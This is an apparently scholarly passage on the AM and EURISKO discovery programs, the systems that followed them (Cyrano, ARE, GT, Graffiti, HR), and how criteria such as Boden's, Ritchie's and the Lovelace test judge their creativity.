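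Dietterich wanted experiments of this kind. He counted AM as a success because it had behaved in new and interesting ways, but called it a "methodological failure" because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to find out why. By 1987 Lenat and his collaborators had offered three explanations. The latest, by Lenat and Feigenbaum, was that a program must already contain "a massive fraction of consensus reality". Dietterich objected that none of the three had been rigorously tested. He applied the same criticism to his own hypothesis, which he was then testing, and said AM was far from the only program with this problem.

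The complaint is a little harsh on Lenat, who did more follow-up than was usual. Haase remarked that AI projects of the time were generally "let lie" after brief attention and a handful of examples, whereas Lenat spent years trying to explain AM's limits. Lenat had also experimented on AM itself, but mainly on the parts that were quick to change. His later explanations concerned the rules, the form of the definitions and the program's general knowledge, none of which he had varied in AM under controlled conditions.

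## Attempts to rebuild and improve on AM

Ken Haase had begun one follow-up study before Dietterich complained about the lack of them. At MIT in the mid-1980s, he set out to rebuild EURISKO as a program called Cyrano. He worked from published reports, conversations with Lenat and some hours using EURISKO at Xerox's research center. His first prototype copied most of EURISKO's control structure and reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. Cyrano also started from set operations and arrived at numbers and several operations on them.

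This partly answers Ritchie and Hanna, who had doubted that anyone could build on Lenat's descriptions. But Haase doesn't specify which half of AM's performance he reproduced, and he had help that ordinary readers of the thesis lacked. He also arrived at a new explanation of why AM had stalled.

### Closure, and the operation AM used once

Haase accepted Lenat and Brown's point that small changes to short Lisp programs often give meaningful mathematics, but thought it only partly explained AM's results. By his count, multiplication was one step from AM's starting definitions and divisors-of was only five steps away, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. He was more impressed that AM had defined numbers and primes, because these gave it new material to work on.

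A program can continue in this way only if the concepts it creates can be inputs to the process that created them, a requirement Haase called closure. AM's rule about overlapping concepts meets this requirement because it takes two classes of objects and returns a third, which the rule can then take as input. The rule that restricts an operation to a narrower kind of input also meets it, because the result is another operation.

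Canonize, which produced AM's numbers by replacing every element of a list with T, does not have this property. AM used it only once, and Haase argued that its design made this inevitable.

His first objection is that Canonize relied on a division of bags into classes without recording it. "Has the same length as" divides all bags into classes, one for each size. AM ended up with a particular bag, such as T, T, T, to stand for all the bags of three elements, but treated it as just another bag. Because AM had no concept of the class, no later rule could examine the class or compare it with others.

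The second objection is that Canonize was more limited than Lenat's general description suggested. Haase says it recognized only a handful of ways to divide lists into classes, based on simple changes such as reordering, replacing, adding or deleting elements. Canonize could handle the length of ordinary lists, because two lists have the same length if replacing elements can turn one into the other. But a number was a bag of Ts, which had too little internal structure for Canonize to work on. Reordering the Ts or replacing one with another changes nothing, and adding and deleting them can turn any number into any other, which puts all numbers into a single class.

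### From lists to remainders

Cyrano replaced Canonize with an operation that used a relation to build classes, mapping each object to the class of everything related to it. For the relation "has the same length as", it mapped a three-element list to the class of all three-element lists. Cyrano stored this class in the same network as its other concepts, so the operation could in principle be applied to it too.

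Operations could move up to the new level too. Joining a three-element list to a four-element list always gives seven elements, whatever the elements are. Joining lists therefore becomes an operation on classes, and that operation is addition. Haase hoped that the program would later divide the numbers themselves into classes and so reach modular numbers, the arithmetic of remainders. Here is how two rounds could go, using division by 3 for the second:

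| What the program divides | Relation | Resulting classes | Operation carried up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | Has the same length as | One class for each length | Joining lists becomes addition |
| Numbers | Differs by a multiple of 3 from | {0, 3, 6, …}, {1, 4, 7, …} and {2, 5, 8, …} | Addition becomes addition of remainders |

AM lacked the concept of remainders, which was needed to explain its conjecture about the primes 3, 5, 7. The three classes in the table reduce the conjecture to three cases, one for each class that the first number can be in. Haase's design therefore addressed a gap that Lenat had noticed in a different way.

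Cyrano could also represent the kind of fact that justifies moving an operation up a level. It recorded each suspected regularity as a test class and a confirmation class. For the claim that a function preserves a relation, the test class held pairs of cases whose inputs had the relation, and the confirmation class held pairs whose outputs had it. Cyrano kept the claim as long as every known member of the test class was also in the confirmation class. This method covered more than AM's stock conjectures, but it still depended on examples.

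Cyrano then had to choose among relations, since almost any relation produces classes. Using "is less than", for example, it could assign 5 to the class of all numbers above 5 and 6 to the class of all numbers above 6, which is nearly the same class. Cyrano tried each division on a random sample and rejected those whose classes covered too much of the whole. This test is sensible for "is less than", but a strict size limit would also reject the odd numbers and the even numbers, since each class makes up half of the whole numbers.

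In 1987 Haase wrote that Cyrano had not advanced far enough to show how to choose among such divisions, and he still described modular numbers as something the program would reach. He continued the research in his 1990 MIT doctoral thesis, *Invention and exploration in discovery*, which Marvin Minsky supervised.

Haase's diagnosis explains very well why AM made only one leap of this kind, but it explains less convincingly why AM's work as a whole got worse. After reaching numbers, AM kept using operations that did satisfy closure, such as repeating, inverting and restricting, for a long time, and these produced its useless concepts as well as its good ones. Closure lets a program keep producing concepts but doesn't ensure that they are any good. Haase saw this too, and expected the share of useful combinations to fall as the program's vocabulary grew. He thought the program would eventually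 have to revise its own search methods, as Lenat had wanted EURISKO to do.

### Fewer rules: Shen's ARE

Wei-Min Shen, whose brute-force experiment Dietterich had cited against Lenat, published a full account of his program ARE in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1990. Critics had complained that AM needed very many rules to get its results. Shen wanted to replace most of AM's ways of making concepts with a few functional transformations, operations that take functions and return new ones.

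A few transformations can go a long way. Take three of AM's methods: repeating an operation, inverting it, and giving it the same input twice. Starting from addition, they lead to all the other operations that Dietterich listed for Shen's program:

| Start with | Same input twice | Inverse | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Doubling | Subtraction | Multiplication |
| Multiplication | Squaring | Division | Exponentiation |
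| Exponentiation | – | Logarithm | Iterated exponentiation |

The last two operations, halving and the square root, are the inverses of doubling and squaring. Three ideas and one starting point are enough to produce all eleven operations, even though they look varied.

Shen reported that ARE used small sets of transformations and heuristics to create all the concepts that AM had reached and some others. It could also make new transformations out of old ones. For instance, "repeat, then invert" can serve as a single step that turns addition into division and multiplication into the logarithm. Shen hoped that applying closure to the transformations as well as the concepts would let a program refresh itself indefinitely. EURISKO's rules for changing rules had a similar purpose, but Lenat had attempted something harder, since his rules also had to judge when a line of work was promising.

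ARE is good evidence that AM's many rules for making concepts contained a lot of redundancy. But Shen's paper was mainly about what a program can create, and much less about when it should. AM's slowdown when it chose tasks at random from the whole agenda suggests that deciding when to create something is at least as hard. Even a program with three transformations produces three new functions from every old one, and then three more from each of those.

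### Recipes for graphs: Epstein's GT

AM usually learned about a concept by testing its definition on whatever objects were available. This could be very wasteful, as with the random pairs of lists that were almost never equal. Susan Epstein avoided this waste in GT (Graph Theorist), which she described in papers of 1987 and 1988. A graph here is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines.

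Epstein wrote each property as a recipe for building the graphs that have it. A recipe has one or more starting graphs, an operation that enlarges a graph, and a condition on where the operation may be used. For example, the recipe for trees, which are connected graphs with no closed loops, starts with a single point and repeatedly adds a new point, joined by one line to a point already there. This recipe can build every tree and only trees.

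A program with such a recipe can generate any number of correct examples. It can also prove things, which AM could not. For example, every tree is connected because the recipe builds every tree from a single point, which is connected, by attaching new points, which keeps the graph connected. GT could prove that one property implied another, or that two properties could never occur together. It could also combine properties into new ones; "connected" and "has no closed loops", for instance, together define trees.

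All this depended on Epstein defining the starting properties as recipes, and it can be hard to find a recipe that produces every graph with some property and no others. GT was also built for graph theory alone, whereas Lenat had wanted rules that worked anywhere. Her results support his later view that a representation suited to the subject matters more than a large stock of rules. They also show that someone has to work out that representation before the program can start.

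### Graffiti and its readers

In the mid-1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz, a mathematician at the University of Houston, started Graffiti, a program that looked for inequalities between numerical properties of graphs. It used properties that mathematicians had already defined and didn't invent concepts. Fajtlowicz had given up most of AM's ambitions, but he had more effect on mathematics than anyone else who worked on such programs in those years.

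One such property is the average distance between two points, counted in lines along the shortest route. Another is the independence number, the size of the largest group of points with no two joined by a line. Graffiti kept a collection of graphs with the values of many such properties. It proposed that one property was never larger than another, or than a simple combination of others, then checked the proposal against the whole collection and rejected it if it found a single exception.

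Far too many inequalities survive a check like this, and most are dull. Fajtlowicz's best-known filter, the Dalmatian heuristic, kept a new conjecture only if it gave a tighter limit than all the earlier ones for at least one graph in the collection. Suppose that the program already has a statement that average distance is never more than the greatest distance between any two points, which is obviously true. Four points in a row show whether other statements add anything:

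| Upper limit on average distance | Value for four points in a row | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest distance | 3 | Already known |
| Number of points | 4 | Rejected, since it is never the tighter limit |
| Independence number | 2 | Kept, since it is tighter here |

The actual average distance in this graph is 10/6, or about 1.67, so the limit of 2 is fairly close.

The last inequality in the table was a real Graffiti conjecture, and Fan Chung proved in 1988 that it holds for every connected graph. Fajtlowicz circulated the program's conjectures in a running list called *Written on the Wall*, which reached Paul Erdős and other leading specialists. Mathematicians wrote dozens of papers proving or refuting conjectures from the list.

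Some of Graffiti's conjectures were hard to refute. One was that the number of colors needed to give joined points in a graph different colors is never more than the rank of the graph's adjacency matrix. This matrix is a table of zeros and ones that records which points are joined, and its rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which none is a combination of the others. In 1989, Noga Alon and Paul Seymour found a counterexample, a graph with 64 points that needs 32 colors but whose matrix has rank 29. A modest collection of small graphs would not have included it. Cyriel van Nuffelen had already proposed the same conjecture in 1976.

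Fajtlowicz could add counterexamples to the collection to keep the program from repeating the same sort of mistake. The mathematicians who read the list were in effect part of the system, because they did the proving that AM had no means of doing and decided which conjectures deserved the effort.

That makes Graffiti's success easier to assess than AM's. Lenat judged AM's output himself, while Chung, Alon and Seymour had no stake in Fajtlowicz's program. Their work shows that a simple filter can find statements that experts consider worth their time. But we learn little from it about how to invent a concept like the primes, because people chose every quantity that Graffiti compared. The Dalmatian heuristic would be hard to adapt to inventing concepts, because it compares how tight bounds are, and definitions can't be ranked that way.

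### HR and its production rules

Simon Colton took up concept invention again at the University of Edinburgh in the late 1990s, working with Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh. Their program, HR, is named after the mathematicians G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan.

HR stored each concept as a definition together with a table of examples. It had roughly ten production rules in place of AM's 242 heuristics, and each rule made a new table from one or two old ones. Size counted the entries for each object. Split kept only the rows with a particular value. Compose combined the conditions of two concepts, and Negate picked out the objects that failed a condition. Every rule produced a table of the same form, which any rule could use next, so HR satisfied Haase's closure requirement by construction.

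HR builds the primes from the concept "a divides n" in two steps. Size counts the divisors of each number, and Split keeps the numbers that have exactly two. Refactorable numbers, HR's best-known invention, start with the same count. Compose then combines the count with the original concept to give the numbers that are divisible by their own number of divisors.

| Number | Its divisors | How many | Prime | Refactorable |
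|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 2 | Yes | No |
| 8 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 4 | No | Yes |
| 9 | 1, 3, 9 | 3 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 1, 2, 5, 10 | 4 | No | No |
| 12 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 | 6 | No | Yes |

In Lenat's account of the primes, a researcher looks at numbers with very few divisors because they are an extreme case. HR did not select 2 on that basis. Its Split operation could just as well keep the numbers with three or four divisors, and HR selected which results to develop afterwards.

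HR also detected that the odd refactorable numbers it had found were all perfect squares. This is true of all odd refactorable numbers. A refactorable number has its number of divisors as one of its divisors, and all the divisors of an odd number are odd, so an odd refactorable number must have an odd number of divisors. Only perfect squares do, because divisors come in pairs whose product is the number itself, such as 2 and 5 for 10, and only a perfect square has one left over, its square root.

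Colton published the concept in 1999 in the *Journal of Integer Sequences*, under the title "Refactorable Numbers – A Machine Invention". The sequence had been missing from the Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, the standard reference for checking whether a sequence is known. He later learned that Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had published the same concept in 1990 under the name "tau numbers". They had also proved that the proportion of whole numbers that are tau numbers approaches zero as one counts higher.

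HR had no access to Kennedy and Cooper's paper, so it still derived the concept independently. The concept was new to Colton and absent from the encyclopedia, but it was not new to mathematics. Similarly, Ramanujan had studied AM's maximally divisible numbers in 1915. The earlier paper can also be read as a point in HR's favor, because two mathematicians had thought the concept worth a paper without a program suggesting it.

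HR made other contributions that don't depend on this case. By 2000, Colton, Bundy and Walsh had reported that the encyclopedia had accepted 17 sequences invented by HR, each with a conjecture HR had also supplied. They had given the program access to the encyclopedia so that it could compare its sequences with known ones. One of its conjectures was that if the divisors of a number add up to a prime, then the number of divisors is also prime. The five divisors of 16, for instance, add up to 31. The conjecture is true and not hard to prove, though few people would think of it.

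In subjects with a short list of axioms, such as group theory, HR also passed each conjecture to Otter, an automatic theorem prover. If Otter failed to prove it, HR used another program, MACE, to look for a counterexample. HR then added any counterexample to its tables, much as Fajtlowicz did for Graffiti. AM had once merged two operations because of a false assumption about perfect squares, and a program with a prover can avoid many such errors. The prover also helps identify uninteresting conjectures, because a statement that Otter proves at once is probably too obvious to be interesting.

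### Measures of interestingness

All these programs produced more than anyone could use, so their authors had to write down what made a result interesting. In AM, Lenat had spread this knowledge over hundreds of rules and the functions that rated their reasons. Colton put it into a short list of numerical measures that anyone could inspect:

| Measure | What HR calculated | What it rewarded |
|---|---|---|
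| Comprehensibility | The number of concepts in the derivation | Short derivations |
| Parsimony | The size of the table of examples | Compact tables |
| Applicability | The share of known objects that the concept covers | Concepts with plenty of examples |
| Novelty | How many other concepts sort the objects into the same groups | Unusual ways of sorting |
| Surprisingness, for conjectures | How much the derivations of the two sides have in common | Links between distant concepts |

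The user gave each measure a weight, and HR developed the concepts with the highest weighted totals first. This method is clearer than AM's, in which the effect of any one rating was hard to trace, and it makes the measures' gaps easier to see.

The primes and the refactorable numbers are both two steps from "a divides n". They also have the same applicability from 1 to 10, where there are four primes (2, 3, 5 and 7) and four refactorable numbers (1, 2, 8 and 9). But the primes are the basis of number theory because they give unique factorization. Nothing comparable is true of the refactorable numbers, so they are a curiosity.

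A program can learn whether a concept is important only by working on it for a while, but the measures are supposed to help it decide which concepts to work on. AM had a partial solution, because a concept's Worth could rise when it turned up in good conjectures, and Lenat's experiments showed how much the program depended on this. Early measures based on length and number of examples seem good enough for discarding worthless concepts, but they are poor at identifying the few on which a whole subject will depend.

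The weights are another difficulty, because a user who tries several settings and reports the one that produced refactorable numbers has done some of the choosing for the program. Lenat had the same problem when he picked rules with the primes in mind, although ten general production rules leave much less room for it than 242 heuristics.

### Running the old code again

None of these programs was a copy of AM. Steven Tanimoto wrote Pythagoras as a new program for a textbook, though Paraprogramming Dispatches' *Some documents on AM and EURISKO* calls it a basic AM clone. According to White_Flame, no copy of AM had remained in public circulation.

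In 2023, a programmer known online as White_Flame found a copy of AM. White_Flame had earlier remarked in an online chat that Lenat invited readers to take the program, then became very protective of his software a few years later. Because "AM" is a hopeless search term, White_Flame searched for the odd file names in Lenat's thesis. They led to Lenat's directories in SAILDART, an archive of the Stanford laboratory's computer that Bruce Baumgart maintains. The directories also held EURISKO and files for the Traveller game, which were less neatly separated than AM's files.

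The recovered AM isn't quite the program that Lenat described. According to white-flame's notes, the files date from about 1977, a year after the thesis. One of the four files that Lenat told readers to load had become two. The printout of Lenat's code at Stanford is from December 1975, some months before AM reached the results in the thesis.

The effort to revive EURISKO is further along than the one for AM. The notes on AM's files don't mention a run, but a programmer with the user name seveno4 got EURISKO working in Medley, a version of Interlisp, and has published instructions for running it. The surviving EURISKO code is therefore complete enough to run. The instructions don't mention any discoveries, so the rerun hasn't yet confirmed Lenat's stories about R26, H59 or the winning fleets.

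If such a program starts on a modern system but then crashes, the cause might be an error in the conversion or a fault that the original also had in 1981. Interlisp had a feature called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", which corrected simple programming mistakes and carried on, so old code can contain errors that never mattered on the original system. EURISKO also altered the Lisp system it ran in. Paraprogramming Dispatches quotes Lenat's account of how EURISKO discovered atoms, the basic symbols of Lisp, by comparing two tests of equality. It could then overwrite data attached to the atoms and so wreck its own environment, which Lenat found hard to prevent.

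A recent project on the Logic Theorist gives some idea of what a careful rerun can find. *Executable Archaeology* (2026) describes getting two versions of the program working, the one published in 1956 and a later one about ten times as long. The researchers found that the 1956 version can find the steps of a proof and detect that it has succeeded, but cannot put the steps together and print the proof. Readers could have worked this out from the listing, but decades of writing about the program had drawn little attention to it. Some of the later version's behavior depended on a detail of its programming language that no manual seems to document, and the researchers discovered this detail only by running the code.

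AM's code could settle similar questions, including one about Canonize. Haase based his criticism on Lenat's reports, conversations and his own reconstruction, and he doesn't mention reading AM's code. A programmer who gets AM running could record every call to Canonize after AM reaches numbers, then give Canonize "differs by a multiple of 3 from" as the looser relation and ordinary equality as the stricter one. If Haase was right, Canonize will fail to find the standard representatives 0, 1 and 2, even though the programmer has supplied the relation.

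## Criteria for machine creativity, applied to AM

A faithful rerun could show what AM did, but people might still disagree about whether it originated anything. Lenat suggested ways of judging this in his thesis, and philosophers and computer scientists have since proposed others. AM's record is detailed enough to try most of them.

### Lenat's ten measures

Lenat listed ten ways to judge AM. Five of them concern what the program did:

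| Measure | Lenat's verdict |
|---|---|
| Final discoveries | Two ideas were new to him and unexpected. Almost everything else was already known or worthless |
| Distance covered | AM climbed two levels from sets, to numbers and then to primes and divisibility |
| Quality of the route | About 130 of 200 new concepts were worth at least a look, and about two dozen were significant |
| Dealings with the user | AM needed little guidance. The best possible guidance made it two or three times as fast |
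| Plausible reasoning | Its conjectures were believable, but it often misjudged what a task would be worth |

The other five criteria concern AM as a research project, and a program could do well on all of them without producing any good ideas. They cover how AM performed in experiments, how easy it was to experiment on, what it implied for teaching and research, what questions it raised, and how it compared with other programs.

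Lenat's verdict on the route AM took is unclear. By his count, nearly two thirds of the new concepts were defensible, yet on the same page he wrote that half of AM's adventures were poorly grounded. He counted two moments of insight and about twenty times as many of "stupid misdirection", and wrote that AM wasted a huge amount of time on dead ends. But he also reported that AM averaged 1.5 tasks on each bad concept and about twice as many on each good one. On those averages, about a fifth of the tasks spent on new concepts went to bad ones. *Evaluating AM* (1979), a revision of the chapter for a book, keeps the tallies but omits the harsher remarks.

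Lenat counted a final discovery as new only if neither he nor the user had known the idea beforehand. If Lenat had known it, he might have unconsciously encoded a path to it in his rules, and a user who knew it might have guided AM there. He also mentioned a stricter version, in which the idea must be missing from the whole written record of mathematics. In a footnote on the word "new", he broke off with the remark "I feel philosophy slipping in".

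Two ideas met his condition: the maximally divisible numbers, which have more divisors than any smaller number, and the use of Goldbach's conjecture on angles. Only the result about angles could meet the stricter version, because Ramanujan had already defined maximally divisible numbers in 1915. In his opening chapter, Lenat denies that AM found any mathematics new to mankind purely on its own, but in his evaluation he credits it with a couple of such ideas. The evidence fits the opening chapter better.

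Lenat's condition is a sensible safeguard against the programmer's knowledge leaking into the program, but it measures how good the evidence is, not how original the program was. If Lenat had read Ramanujan's paper before writing AM, the same run would have been credited with one discovery instead of two. The condition also can't rule out every leak, since a programmer can build in a path without knowing where it leads.

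### New to the program or new to history

In *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined a creative idea as one that is novel, surprising and valuable. An idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person or program that produces it, and H-creative (H for historical) if nobody has had it before. She considered P-creativity more fundamental, because the explanation of how someone arrives at a new idea is the same whether or not somebody else had it first.

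By this standard, AM's numbers and primes were new only to AM. So were the maximally divisible numbers, although they surprised its author. HR's refactorable numbers were likewise new only to HR. Lenat's condition falls between Boden's two, since it requires an idea to be new to the people around the program.

Boden also divided creativity by how the ideas arise:

| Kind | What happens | A case from AM |
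|---|---|---|
| Combination | Familiar ideas come together in an unfamiliar way | An analogy between numbers and angles carries Goldbach's conjecture into geometry |
| Exploration | Someone searches an established way of thinking for things its rules allow | Multiplication with the same number twice gives squaring |
| Transformation | Someone changes a rule that defines the way of thinking, which makes new ideas possible | Equality becomes "has the same length as", which leads to numbers |

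Boden put AM and EURISKO on her short list of programs that went beyond exploration to transformation, though the cases in the table are not hers. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), her example of a human transformation is the chemist Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring. If all organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, a ring would be impossible. Kekulé dropped that constraint and opened up a new branch of chemistry.

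One objection is that AM transformed nothing, because its rules and its 25 kinds of facet never changed and everything it found was already within their reach. Boden answers this objection for genetic algorithms, which alter a population of designs or rules at random and keep the best. The procedure that makes the changes stays fixed, but she still counts the result as transformation because the rules it works on have changed. AM's heuristics acted on its definitions in the same way. Boden also accepts that there is no sharp line between transforming a space and tweaking it, and recommends counting superficial tweaks as exploration.

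The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is exploratory or transformational. A small edit gave AM the concept "same length", which led to arithmetic, while an equally small edit that gives "has the same first element" leads to no new area of mathematics. The label "transformational" therefore describes a change's results as much as the change itself. EURISKO is a better candidate for transformational creativity than AM because it could add facets and rules, but it found its winning fleets largely by exploring extreme values within the rules of a game.

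Boden did not think transformation was enough for creativity, because the new ideas must also be valuable. She wrote that AM "notoriously" produced far more useless items than powerful ideas, and that its judgments of interestingness were often wrong by human standards. Lenat's tallies support the first criticism if "useless" covers everything outside the two dozen significant concepts, but he put the truly worthless ones at only about a third. His results fit the second criticism less well, because he reported that the bad concepts ended with much lower Worths than the good ones, with only two exceptions according to *Evaluating AM*. The two accounts are compatible if AM was bad at predicting which lines of work would succeed, and so started too many poor ones, but soon rated most of them low.

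EURISKO has stronger outside support for its creativity than AM does. Boden counts its three-dimensional chip as new to history because, by her account, it earned a patent, which requires that an invention not be obvious to an expert. No one with a duty to be skeptical comparable to a patent examiner's ever examined AM's concepts.

### Ritchie's criteria and AM's tallies

Graeme Ritchie, who criticized AM in 1984, later tried to make judgments of creativity measurable. He published a first set of criteria in 2001 and a revised set of 18 in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (2007). The revised criteria start from two ratings, each from 0 to 1, for everything a program produces. Typicality is how clearly an item belongs to the intended kind, such as jokes or poems, and value is how good an example it is. Ritchie assesses novelty indirectly, by comparing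 the results with the inspiring set, the known examples that guided the building of the program.

He looks only at the output, not at how the program works. He argues that people usually judge one another's creativity without knowing the mental processes behind it, and that a definition favoring certain mechanisms would make it circular to ask which mechanisms lead to creativity. Lenat had taken the opposite view when he made the quality of AM's route to its results one of his measures.

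Let R be the set of results, V the results whose value is above some chosen level, and I the inspiring set, and let n count the members of a set. R − I then means the results that are not in the inspiring set. Each criterion compares a quantity with a threshold, and these four can be worked out roughly for AM:

- **Valuable results:** n(V) / n(R)
- **Results outside the inspiring set:** 1 − n(I ∩ R) / n(R), where I ∩ R is the known examples that the program reproduced
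- **Results that are both new and valuable:** n(V − I) / n(R)
- **New results that are valuable:** n(V − I) / n(R − I)

AM's 200 new concepts are the set of results (R), and Lenat's two dozen significant ones can serve as the valuable subset (V). The inspiring set is harder to specify, because Ritchie allows it to be either everything relevant that the designer knew or only the items the program was meant to reproduce. Under the broad definition, it includes nearly all of AM's 130 acceptable concepts, because Lenat said that, apart from his two new ideas, AM's concepts were mostly either known or worthless. Under a narrow definition, it might contain only addition, multiplication, divisors-of and primes, which Lenat had traced backwards before AM found them.

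| Quantity | Everything Lenat knew | The four concepts he had traced |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable results | 24/200 = 0.12 | 24/200 = 0.12 |
| Results outside the inspiring set | 72/200 = 0.36 | 196/200 = 0.98 |
| Both new and valuable | 2/200 = 0.01 | 20/200 = 0.10 |
| New results that are valuable | 2/72 = 0.03 | 20/196 = 0.10 |

The figure of 2 is generous, because the result about angles came from the separate geometry experiment and was a conjecture rather than a concept. On the wide reading, AM looks moderately novel, at 0.36, but nearly all of that novelty comes from concepts Lenat considered worthless. On the narrow reading, the share of results that are both new and valuable is ten times as high. Neither reading is obviously right. For instance, Lenat clearly knew about square roots, but there is little sign that he designed AM to produce them.

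Typicality adds little to an assessment of AM. Ritchie points out that some of his criteria give trivial results for mathematical programs because these programs produce only well-formed concepts or conjectures, whereas a poetry program can fail to write a poem.

A more serious weakness is that Lenat, who wrote the program, did all the rating. He decided which concepts were acceptable and which were significant, and set no standard in advance. Ritchie had in mind human judges working under controlled conditions. Kim Binsted had done something like this for JAPE, a program that makes punning riddles. She showed children its riddles along with published jokes and random non-jokes. The children could tell JAPE's riddles from the non-jokes but found the published jokes funnier. Lenat suggested a similar survey for AM in a footnote, where he described how psychiatrists had rated transcripts of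 PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. Mathematicians could still do the rating if they were given AM's definitions without the names or Lenat's comments.

Even scores based on independent ratings would call for caution. Lamb (2018) surveyed ways to evaluate creative programs and warned that many have questionable reliability and validity, and that many have little basis in the psychology or philosophy of human creativity. AM's scores depend most on the choice of inspiring set, which nobody recorded at the time.

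For Ritchie, a program could be worth building even if its results were not original. One of his criteria is the share of the inspiring set that a program reproduces, n(I ∩ R) / n(I). On the narrow reading, this share is 1 for AM. He recalled a point from his critique with Hanna, that a mechanical route from sets to many known concepts would have been a useful result even if AM had found nothing original.

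### Fine-tuning

A program can reproduce known ideas because it is powerful or because its author arranged for it to do so. Colton, Pease and Ritchie (2001), in *The Effect of Input Knowledge on Creativity*, proposed a way to tell the difference. Their motivation was the philosopher Karl Popper's requirement that an explanation have support beyond the fact it was meant to explain. If someone says that a rat died because it ate poison, they need evidence besides the dead rat, such as poison in its stomach. Similarly, a rule added so that a program will find primes is justified only if it also leads to something else.

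To test a piece of knowledge, such as a rule, one runs the program with and without it and collects the valuable results that disappear. If these lost results form a set D, the degree of fine-tuning is

ft = n(D ∩ I) / n(D − I)

This is the number of lost results that were in the inspiring set, divided by the number that were not. A figure above 1 means that the rule contributes more known ideas than new ones. If every lost result was in the inspiring set, the denominator is zero, and the rule counts as fine-tuned.

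Colton and colleagues thought AM would score above 1 for at least one rule, but they didn't run AM or calculate the score. Like Ritchie and Hanna, they suspected that Lenat had added some knowledge solely so that AM would treat bags as numbers. They also noted that AM had 242 rules but usually produced only about 180 concepts in a session.

A rough calculation makes their conclusion less certain. Suppose that removing the step from bags to numbers would eliminate all two dozen of AM's significant concepts. If the inspiring set is everything Lenat knew, 22 of the lost concepts are known and 2 are new, so ft is 11, which indicates heavy fine-tuning. If the set is only the four concepts he had traced, ft is 4/20, or 0.2, and the step looks like a useful general addition. In both cases the lost concepts include the maximally divisible numbers, so the step did not lead only to what Lenat was aiming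 for.

Comparing the number of rules with the number of concepts is less informative, because the totals would be similar whether a program had one rule per concept or every rule contributed to many concepts. Colton had also introduced each of HR's production rules so that HR could reinvent a particular known concept. He defended this on the grounds that the rules then worked elsewhere. For example, a rule he wrote to find a kind of element in group theory led HR to the square numbers. That is a good defense, and AM's geometry run is the same sort of evidence.

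### The Lovelace test

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned this objection into a test in 2001. A program passes the Lovelace test if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces some output.
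2. The output comes from a process the program can repeat, not from a chance hardware fault.
3. Its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the program produced it.

AM fails on the third condition, even for its best idea. Lenat could list the reasons AM kept working on numbers with many divisors. These numbers were the opposite extreme to the primes, which had already proved interesting. They were also neither very common nor very rare, followed no obvious pattern, and had a simple definition. EURISKO fails too, since the rule H59 and the Möbius-strip circuit puzzled its makers only for a while. Surprising the designer isn't enough to meet the condition, because the designer can study the program for as long as necessary.

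Dietterich and Lenat's side later disagreed about why so many of AM's steps led to worthwhile results. Nobody doubted that Lenat could explain how the program had taken any particular step.

The test is too strict to be a good definition of creativity. A program that prints its reasons is more likely to fail than one built to be impenetrable. People also do not normally withdraw credit for an idea when they learn how someone arrived at it. Poincaré described how some of his discoveries came to him, and they are no less creative for that. Boden's project was to explain human creativity, which would be self-defeating if an explanation abolished it. The test is better understood as a way of making Lovelace's objection precise, because it shows how much someone would have to demand of a program to be sure that its designer had supplied nothing.

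### The argument from hindsight

The most serious case against AM doesn't depend on any one set of criteria. It has four premises:

1. Lenat took AM's rules from the ways in which mathematicians had reached known results.
2. Rules chosen in this way lead back to those results.
3. Everything AM found followed from its rules and starting concepts.
4. Whatever follows from what a programmer put in is the programmer's achievement, not the program's.

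If all four are true, AM originated nothing.

Lenat more or less conceded where AM's rules came from. He wrote that one could assemble them by analyzing a great many discoveries and adding new rules "whenever necessary", and that AM had an "unfair" advantage because its heuristics came from mathematicians.

It is less clear that such rules lead only to known results. AM produced sensible results in geometry without any new rules, which is evidence against that claim, although the existing rules suited geometry unusually well.

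The maximally divisible numbers are a better counterexample. Lenat was not aiming for them and didn't know that anyone had studied them. But to reach them, the rule about extreme cases that leads to the primes, which he was aiming for, only has to be applied to numbers with very many divisors instead of very few. So a rule taken from a known discovery led to a result its author had not foreseen, though only one step from the original.

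The premise that everything followed from AM's rules and starting concepts is true, but it can mean two things. In a logical sense, the program contained its results from the start, just as the axioms of geometry contain every theorem. That doesn't give Euclid credit for theorems that other people proved from his axioms centuries later. In a stronger sense, a program contains a result if its author has already worked out the route to it. Lenat had done this for the primes, but not for the maximally divisible numbers. Boden makes a similar distinction. She writes that a computer can do only what its program enables it to do, but that if programmers could tell it explicitly what to do, there would be no bugs.

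The argument therefore works only if its last premise, about credit, applies even when the programmer had not foreseen the result. People inherit heuristics too, and if using them ruled out originality, hardly any mathematician would be original. Lenat thought that teaching heuristics was a major purpose of university mathematics, and nobody credits a teacher with every theorem a student proves using the teacher's methods.

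Students, however, go on to form their own heuristics, which AM couldn't do. Lenat suggested, as a question for historians, that the development of mathematics might essentially be the development of new heuristics. His example was non-Euclidean geometry. Bolyai and Lobachevsky found that a system could go against intuition and still be consistent and interesting, and later mathematicians routinely tried counterintuitive systems. If Lenat was right, AM could have some originality, but at best only that of a student who applies the teacher's methods well and never adds to them.

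Lenat's own reaction is the most interesting reply to the argument. He disliked how much time AM spent on numbers with many divisors, because he "knew" that primes were infinitely more valuable. He was just as unhappy about AM's use of Goldbach's conjecture in geometry. He later called AM's reasons in both cases "unassailable". So he can't have passed on to AM a belief that these particular topics were promising, because he believed the opposite.

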